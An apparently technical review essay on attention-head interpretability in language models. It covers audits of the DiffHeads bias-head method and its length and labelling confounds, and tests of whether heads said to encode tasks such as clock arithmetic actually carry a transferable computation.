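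Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always make answers fairer either. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested gender bias with multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always an option such as "Cannot be determined". Reasoning raised the share of correct answers in a Llama model from 43 to 76 per cent on one benchmark, but lowered it on three of four benchmarks in the same Qwen model that Han and colleagues used. In the Qwen models that Pearman and colleagues examined, reasoning balanced the heads' attention between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words, but didn't consistently reduce the activity of the heads linked to biased answers.

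### A control map for answer length

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited DiffHeads on the same two models. Alam asked 60 questions in both the direct and step-by-step styles, with a role-playing persona that encourages stereotyped answers. Direct answers were again unfair more often. In Qwen, 80.0 per cent of direct answers were unfair, compared with 22.5 per cent of step-by-step answers. In Llama, the figures were 77.8 and 16.7 per cent.

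Alam then made a fairness map of each model, which lists how much higher each head scores on unfair answers than on fair ones. As a control, Alam made a length map from the same scores by ignoring the labels and splitting the answers into long and short. The two maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, although they should look different if the fairness map reflects bias. The supposed bias heads were mostly the heads that score lowest on long answers. Of the ten heads that ranked highest for bias, nine in Qwen and eight in Llama were among the ten that ranked lowest for length.

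Response length was an obvious explanation, since a model can name a group in a few words but usually needs more to explain why it won't choose. The fairness maps had split-half reliabilities of 0.950 and 0.959, which fell to about zero when Alam shuffled the labels, so noise wasn't responsible. The control map also tests whether a rival explanation fits the same trained model equally well, which a comparison with random networks can't do.

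However, much of the correlation follows from how the maps are calculated. If the unfair answers were exactly the short ones, both maps would compare the same two groups of answers in opposite directions, so they would correlate at −1 for any head score. Qwen's answers came close to this, since a randomly chosen unfair answer was shorter than a randomly chosen fair one about 88 per cent of the time.

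Alam ran four more checks, and all seemed to support the length explanation, but they used data with the same overlap between length and label. Alam also reports that the association strengthened as the persona became weaker. For the maps, this is true only of direct answers, where the correlation strengthened from −0.725 to −0.970. With both styles together, it weakened from −0.950 to −0.828.

### Breaking the link between length and label

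To separate length from fairness, Alam asked Qwen the same questions with two more prompts, one for a choice with a detailed explanation and the other for one short sentence. This produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. For each prompt, Alam correlated the score of the same ten selected heads with answer length and with the unfair label. Alam had predicted that the score would follow length and have almost no correlation with the label.

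| Prompt | Answers labelled | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

(Alam's text gives the last figure as 0.690.)

Depending on the prompt, the score's correlation with length was strongly negative, close to zero or positive, while its correlation with the label was always positive. For the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1 per cent of the variance in the score. These results weaken the length explanation, which the correlation of −0.758 between score and length across all the prompts together had again seemed to confirm.

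That 1 per cent is less decisive than Alam suggests. These one-sentence answers averaged 10 tokens with a standard deviation of 5.6, and length can't explain much when it barely varies. But the score follows the label even when length is nearly constant, so length can't account for that relationship.

The differences between prompts are stronger evidence against the length explanation. In Alam's analysis, the one-sentence prompt (about 10 tokens) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384) raised the score, but the detailed prompt (about 165) lowered it. A score that only rose or only fell with length couldn't produce this order.

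The prompt itself turned out to be the best single predictor of the score.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Label | 27% |
| Length | 43% |
| Length and label | 52% |
| Prompt | 64% |
| Prompt, length and label | 78% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The 64 per cent also depends on the prompts Alam chose, because four prompts that were more alike would probably have explained less. It also doesn't show which feature of a prompt matters, because the wording, the position of the instruction and the format of the answer all changed together.

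The length map had correctly shown that the score lacked discriminant validity, because it couldn't separate bias from something else in the original data. But the map suggested the wrong cause. A correlation can show that a score is confounded without identifying the confounder. To identify it, a researcher has to change the suspected cause while holding other possible causes as steady as possible, as Alam did with the new prompts.

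### Group names and the fairness label

The label almost always matches whether a group is mentioned, so the steady correlation with the label does not clearly support Han and colleagues. Alam's counts for the one-sentence answers give the following table.

| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The two variables correlate at 0.95, partly by definition, because Alam's labelling program calls an answer unfair only if it finds a group's name in it. Fair answers could also have named groups, but short refusals tended to reject the question instead, as in "Leadership quality isn't defined by race".

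Length and the label together explained 55.0 per cent of the variance in the score for these answers, while length and the mention of a group explained 53.4 per cent. The label and the mention of a group overlap so closely that no statistical adjustment could show which one the heads respond to. A head that only helps the model write "men" or "women" would get the same score as one that makes it favour men. The overlap may be smaller for longer answers, which can name both groups while refusing, but Alam measured it only for the one-sentence prompt.

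Neutral questions in the same form, such as "Which is heavier, iron or cork?", would help test what the score measures. If the same heads scored high when the model chose iron, the score would be measuring commitment to an answer. Alam suggests comparing the probabilities of fixed candidate answers, or using the same prompt for fair and unfair answers.

Other methods avoid the problem of length by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) describes one that removes a small "bias subspace" from the selected heads' outputs and leaves the rest intact. But Alam points out that if the sentences differ only in the word for a group, a high score may again reflect that word.

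### Removing the selected heads

The heads a score selects could cause unfair answers even if the score is hard to interpret. Alam tested this by masking the selected heads on 80 new questions. Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference vector comes from or how many heads they select. Alam tried both the head's own layer and the last layer, then took the top 20 heads for unfair answers and removed any that were also in the top 20 for fair ones, leaving ten.

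The unfairness rate below is the number of unfair answers divided by the number of answers the program could classify as fair or unfair.

| Model | Layer of reference vector | Rate, intact | Rate, heads masked | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Last | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen | Head's own | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama | Head's own | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama | Last | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

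Alam excluded the last row because 31 per cent of the answers could not be classified. Unfairness rose with masking in the other three rows, but only the increase in the second was statistically significant, with eight answers changing from fair to unfair and none the other way.

An experiment with only 80 questions might have been too small to detect an improvement. As a positive control, Alam instead selected heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Masking these heads changed eight answers from fair to unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and none from unfair to fair. The combined p-value was 0.000027. Choosing the heads with the other reference vector gave a similar result, even though the new sets shared only two or three of their ten heads with the old ones.

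This shows that the experiment can detect lost refusals, but it doesn't show that these heads specialise in refusing. The p-value compares the masked model with the intact one, and masking random heads can also destroy refusals. Alam masked ten random sets of heads in each model, replacing each selected head with another from the same layer, and excluded sets that left more than 20 per cent of answers unclassifiable. The remaining sets gave unfairness rates from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. Under an earlier version of the labelling rules, three of the nine usable random sets in Qwen destroyed more refusals than the opposite-label heads did. The opposite-label heads fell outside the random range only in Llama.

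The original contrast isn't dependable either. In Qwen, when the head's own layer was the reference, masking the heads selected for bias eliminated eight refusals, as many as masking the heads selected for refusal did. Both groups may contain heads that refusal depends on.

Two of the random sets in Qwen changed eight or nine answers from unfair to fair, so the experiment could also detect improvements. Results varied so widely across random sets that comparing against only one, as is common in this field, can make almost any result look good or bad. Still, this variation alone is unlikely to explain the original results, because Han and colleagues reported reductions of 0.21 to 0.29, whereas the best random sets in Alam's experiment reduced the rate by 0.12 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama.

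Alam also did not confirm that late layers are especially responsible for bias. In seven of eight analyses, the difference between scores on unfair and fair answers was concentrated in earlier layers than chance would predict, and it was never concentrated in later ones.

### Broken output that looks like success

In the excluded Llama result, the unfairness rate fell by 0.127, which on its own would have looked like a success. Counting the 25 unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" would have made the apparent improvement larger, because only 32 of the 80 answers were labelled unfair, a rate of 0.40.

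Alam attributes the fall to damage to the model, which is plausible because this masking changed the model's next-token predictions more than any other did. However, Alam's automatic check for repetitive or garbled text flagged only one of the 80 answers. The check misses milder corruption, but some of the 25 answers may have been readable text that the labelling program couldn't classify.

An earlier test on 100 questions gives a clearer example. The intact Qwen model gave 98 unfair answers and two fair ones. After Alam masked a random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, two fair ones and 18 that were unclassifiable. There are two ways to calculate the result:

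- If unclassifiable answers count as not unfair, the rate falls from 98 ÷ 100 = 0.98 to 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80.
- If they are left out, the rate is 80 ÷ 82 = 0.976, and nothing has improved.

Many of the changed answers contained errors such as "People from the the north". Of the 19 answers that were no longer unfair, 14 failed the check for broken text, compared with 20 of the other 81.

According to Alam, other researchers had seen this problem but not corrected for it. In one comparison by Vishnu Dasu and colleagues, removing random heads gave the best bias score, although the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about a million times its normal level. Han and colleagues tested their masked models on maths, coding and knowledge, but did not report how many answers to the fairness questions were broken. Broken answers could therefore account for some of their improvement,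 though there is no direct evidence that they did.

### One label for selection and evaluation

DiffHeads uses the judge's label to select heads and then the same kind of label to decide whether masking them worked. Using new questions for the second step prevents the method from succeeding by memorising particular questions, but the label may still not measure prejudice. If it mostly records whether the model names one group, the method will select heads that are active when the model does this. Masking them might make the answers vaguer, and the judge would then label more of them fair even if the model were no less prejudiced.

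The score is circular in a second way. Its reference vector comes from the model's internal vectors for the answer, which the heads helped produce, so each head is compared with a target that includes some of its own output.

Yang and colleagues had recognised the first problem in 2023. As Alam notes, they selected heads with one test of bias and used a different test to measure the effect of masking them. They also masked the heads with the most negative scores, which increased the measured bias, as expected from the scores. The two tests can still share flaws, but a method is less likely to pass both just by changing the form of the answers.

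### What the audit leaves open

Alam's experiment was much smaller than the original, selecting heads with 60 questions instead of from a pool of 2,516, and it labeled the answers with a program instead of a language model. Han and colleagues might have found heads that Alam's smaller sample missed, but the high reliability of the maps makes this less likely. In the earlier test with 100 questions, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers, so there were many to correct, but masking the selected heads changed none of them.

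Both models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Alam ran them in a compressed 4-bit form without testing whether this changed the head scores. The test that separated length from the label used only Qwen. Alam alone checked the labels by hand. The program's labels matched 86.7 per cent of Alam's, but the program reads only the first 250 characters of an answer, and agreement fell to 69.6 per cent for longer answers. This matters because masking the selected heads roughly doubled the length of the answers. Alam estimates that correcting for these errors would make the effect of masking look worse, but the estimate relies on very few long answers.

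Alam could not avoid some differences from the original, because Han and colleagues' equation for selecting heads leaves out the comparison with fair answers that their text describes, and they don't fully define the reference vector. Alam tried two versions and never checked either against the original code, so a third version might select different heads. Han and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could settle much of the dispute by running their own code on all 2,516 questions, comparing the results with at least ten random sets of heads, and counting the broken answers.

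## Heads that encode a task and heads that cause the answer

DiffHeads selects heads by what they write and then masks them to change the answers, but in Alam's audit the masking didn't have the expected effect. Heads said to carry a computation, such as addition, raise a similar problem. A researcher can test whether information about the task is readable from a head's output, or change the output and see what happens to the answer. The label "addition head" usually implies that the head would pass both tests and that it holds something like an instruction to add.

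### Information that the model may not use

Researchers call information decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows, in a two-layer model with one head per layer, that a model doesn't necessarily use decodable information. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket it had to match ruined its performance.

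Probes can also be a poor guide to which layers have a causal effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models and applied the unembedding matrix to the intermediate layers to look for the right answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations, the vector worked even though the answer wasn't readable at any layer, and in three the answer was readable but the vector failed. Nadaf read the layers before inserting the vector, so the 10 cases show that the answer wasn't already readable, not that the vector's effect was unreadable.

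### Causal heads and invariant heads

Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of score head by head. They used seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Their causal score was the function-vector score, averaged over all the formats. Their concept score measures whether a head writes similar outputs for the same concept whatever the format:

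1. Record the head's output at the last token of 1,050 prompts.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables.

The next table shows how many heads appear near the top of both rankings. The last column shows how many heads two random lists of 100 would share.

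| Model | Heads in model | Shared, top 10 | Shared, top 100 | Expected by chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are largely distinct. That is right for the highest-scoring heads, but the two top-100 lists share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the scores are related. However, the patching effects are concentrated in a few heads, so most heads in a causal top 100 have little effect.

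Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so the paper also reports patching between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. In all six directions, the top five heads included at least one of the original function-vector heads and none of the top concept heads. The results from the two directions into multiple-choice prompts are weak evidence, because no head there raised the right answer's probability by more than about 0.02.

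The concept heads can still affect the output. In one experiment, a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French word and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. Opiełka and colleagues then added the summed average outputs of the top heads of each kind, multiplied by ten. The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points.

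| Format that supplied the vector | Function-vector heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept heads didn't work on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to introduce one. A patching score would miss that role because the corrupted prompt no longer shows the task.

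Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the task and pass it to the function-vector heads, or may be a backup circuit that normally does little. If the concept heads detect the task, removing them should change what the function-vector heads write. If they are backups, they should matter more once the function-vector heads are removed. Gong and colleagues' method, which measures heads before and after such a removal, could test this second prediction.

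### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Neuroscientists often compare models with brain recordings, and take a close match as a sign that the two compute something in common. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested this for attention heads. The task is to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, with words or symbols in place of the letters. They scored every head of 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three ways:

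- The brain score compares the head with electrical recordings from the front of people's heads as they looked at the same kinds of pattern. There are eight patterns and so 28 pairs. The score is the correlation between how different the head's outputs are for each pair and how different the human signals are.
- The concept score resembles the one in the earlier study and measures whether the head represents the pattern in the same way across words, symbols and formats.
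- The patching score is the function-vector score, which they estimated by attribution patching in most models.

The brain score was almost unrelated to the patching score, with rank correlations from −0.017 to 0.077 and a mean of 0.017. The brain score's correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33, and was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

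The near-zero correlation could be misleading, because a rank correlation depends mostly on the inactive heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with real patching, although the two methods shared 95 per cent of their top 20 heads. The ablations are better evidence. Pinier and colleagues set heads to zero in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

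| Score that ranked the heads | Largest extra loss, percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point | Models where removal was worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores (2.4 per cent of the total) reduced accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the patching score is a better guide to which heads the model needs than resemblance to brain activity is.

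The 20.7-point loss for concept heads is harder to interpret. It seems to contradict the idea that these heads have little causal effect, but a fifth of a model's heads probably includes many with high patching scores. Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion would separate the effect of concept heads from that of heads with high patching scores.

The random heads were not from the same layers as the selected ones, and this can reverse a conclusion. Some of the brain-like heads attend to whichever symbol occurs only once, which is also where people tend to look. Removing the 800 heads that best fit this "novelty" profile lowered Llama's accuracy by only 8 points, far less than removing random heads did. But in another test, removing 130 novelty heads, chosen to match the layers of a different group, lowered it by 15 points. The layers the 800 heads were in may explain much of why removing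 them had so little effect.

The other group in that test was 130 "repetition" heads, which attend to repeated symbols and tend to have high concept scores. Removing them reduced accuracy from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, even though a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later concept heads every time.

Attention was no better at identifying the heads the model needs, because function-vector heads and novelty heads attended to the same unrepeated symbol. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three code models, which tend to leave a function unfinished if the neighbouring one is unfinished. In each model, the head with the largest patching effect on this behaviour had an induction score of 0.00.

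### Four tests of a head's role

A head might be readable and necessary without holding the computation. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) argues that if a head does hold the computation, moving its activation into another prompt should move the computation too. Quirke ran four tests on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

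- **Necessity.** Set the head's output to zero at every token and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. It should fall further than on the other kinds of problem.
- **Decodability.** Average the head's activations for each kind of problem or operation, and check whether a new activation lies closest to the right average.
- **Same-prompt repair.** Set the head to zero, then restore its original output only at the tokens of the prompt or only at those of the answer.
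- **Cross-prompt transfer.** Move the head's activation from a prompt that requires one operation into a prompt that requires another, and check whether the answer follows the first operation.

The decodability test does little to distinguish the selected heads from others. Probes identified the kind of problem from the selected heads with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy, but they did at least as well on random heads from the same layers. A probe that can identify the kind of problem may also fail to identify the operation. Quirke counts Mistral's head 8.1 as decodable, but the probe on that head picked the right one of five comparisons (largest, smallest, middle, closest or farthest) only 4 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

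The repair test is also weaker than its name suggests, because some repair is guaranteed. Restoring the head's output at every token would return the model exactly to its intact state. The test shows whether the model relies on the head while it processes the question or while it produces the answer.

### The time-arithmetic case

Qwen's results on clock-time problems were among the most promising. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. On every other kind of problem, the drop was at most 0.486 nats. When Quirke removed only the leading head, 0.0, restoring it at the prompt's tokens reversed 82 per cent of the resulting drop, and restoring it at the answer's tokens reversed 6 per cent. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, which is when it would need to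 encode whether to add or subtract.

A transfer test, which copies a head's activation from one prompt into another, could show this. In this example, the receiving prompt asks "What time is it 2 hours before 3:00?", and the right answer is 1:00. The table lists invented source questions that could supply the activation. If the transfer makes the source question's answer more likely, that is weak evidence when a control produces a similar effect.

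| Condition | Question that supplies the activation | What a similar effect in this control would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 2 hours after 3:00 (5:00) | (This is the test itself) |
| Same computation | 4 hours before 10:00 (6:00) | The patch moves the source prompt's general context |
| Same answer | 1 hour after 12:00 (1:00) | The effect follows the answer or the general context |
| Same prompt | 2 hours before 3:00 (1:00) | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
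| Matched random | None; a random vector of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would do |

Moving head 0.0's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. This increase doesn't show that the patch transferred addition, because the source answer's log-probability rose by 1.338 in the same-computation control, where both prompts used the same operation. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from one prompt to the other.

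Quirke used only 25 questions of each kind and gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the control's small lead means little. But the addition prompt had no clear advantage, which counts against the head.

The failure is less surprising because head 0.0 is in the first layer, so it reads token vectors that no layer has processed. Replacing its output at every token of the prompt inserts a mixture of the source prompt's words. Quirke also does not report how accurately addition or subtraction can be read from this head, so the claim that the head encodes the operation is less well supported than the claim that the model needs the head.

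### Heads that do nothing when moved

The other heads that mattered at the prompt's tokens failed in different ways.

| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
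| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126, with similar movement in a control |

Removing head 25.12 worsens performance by 0.453 nats, yet replacing its activation with one from a prompt containing the opposite question changes practically nothing. This is puzzling if the head carries an operation, but a head that writes much the same output on every date problem would behave this way. Quirke didn't try mean ablation, which would leave such a constant output in place.

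Selectivity can also depend on the measure. Removing Qwen's head 23.12 hurt arithmetic more than other problems when Quirke measured log-probability. But when the model wrote out its answers, the removal spoiled 9 per cent of arithmetic answers and up to 10 per cent of answers to another kind of problem. Huang's test of GPT-2 small also failed to show clear selectivity. Removing the five heads selected for a copying task did 0.412 nats of damage on new prompts, compared with an average of 0.029 for random heads, so the selected heads mattered. But this was only 0.139 nats more than the damage on an arithmetic task, a difference within the range for random heads.

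### Whether the transfer test could have succeeded

Quirke ran two positive controls to check that the test can detect a transferable state. In the first, inserting a function vector into Qwen raised its success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent on comparison prompts that didn't specify which comparison to make, but the same vector never worked when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison.

Quirke trained three small models, each from a different random start, to add and subtract digits. One of them developed a compact state that represented the operation. Inserting the average difference between its activations for addition and subtraction switched that model's answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best random vector.

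Quirke acknowledges that these controls are limited. The head transfers had to override an explicit instruction in a large model. In that setting, Quirke tried only one state already known to transfer, and it failed. Both controls also transferred directions in the residual stream instead of head activations. A head could therefore encode the operation and still fail the transfer test.

Quirke also ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. An extension to problems such as (a + b) × c used only Qwen and a direction in the residual stream. The operation was easy to decode, but inserting it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. In one of those two sets of trials, the insertion barely affected the output.

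### Computations that do move between prompts

Other researchers have successfully moved a computation from one prompt to another. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-70B to pick an item from a list, such as the fruit. They copied the query vectors of a set of heads from a prompt where the task was to find the fruit into a prompt where the task was to find the vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86 per cent of the time. Heads they identified using object categories also worked for people's professions (84 per cent), but not for rhymes (4 per cent).

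This design deals with the main problem in Quirke's time case because the two lists share no items, so copying the source prompt's answer would count as a failure. The experiment also shows that heads can override an explicit instruction. But Sharma and colleagues moved queries, which determine where a head attends, and they moved them for many heads together because one head's effect was often too weak. The transfer also worked poorly when the question came before the list. They attribute this to a different strategy, in which the model marks matching items as it processes them.

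A computation may also be divided among heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* describes heads in Gemma-2 9B that add one to an answer. One head raises the logit of the next digit, another lowers the logit of the original digit, and a third favours all larger digits. Adding nine heads' outputs to a prompt that asked for simple copying produced the full "+1" effect. Removing six of the heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test question. Because no single head holds the computation, a researcher who moved one head at a time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had no transferable "+1".

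So Quirke's results show that a head can pass the first three tests even when there is no evidence that it holds a portable state for these operations. They don't show that the models lack such a state, and Quirke doesn't claim that they do.

Like noising and denoising, the concept score and the patching score can disagree without either being wrong, because each can measure a different real property. Using one label for both properties is a mistake, because a reader who learns that a head "represents antonyms" will probably assume that the model uses that head to produce them.

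### The role claims that each test supports

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the operation from the head | Information about the operation reaches the head | Whether the model uses it, and whether other heads carry it too |
| Removing the head harms this task more than others | The model needs something the head writes on these prompts | Whether that is the operation or a constant |
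| Restoring it at certain tokens repairs the damage | The head's contribution matters at those tokens | What it contributes |
| Its activation changes the answer in another prompt, and the controls don't | The activation can redirect the model | Which function it carries, and whether the model normally relies on it |

Even a successful transfer can mislead. *The imposters among us*, a forum post from August 2026, describes function vectors that shift a month forward by a fixed number of months, for example from February to May. When the example prompts contained only a few different months, Llama-3.2-3B performed the task well, and vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical. Inserting the worst set of vectors into prompts without examples raised accuracy from 8 to 26 per cent.

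But whatever the intended shift, about 95 per cent of the time those vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the question. Average accuracy rose because a neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer. The post recommends identifying the most likely rival function and counting only the questions where its answer differs from the intended function's. Here, naming a neighbouring month can be right for a shift of one month but never for a shift of five.
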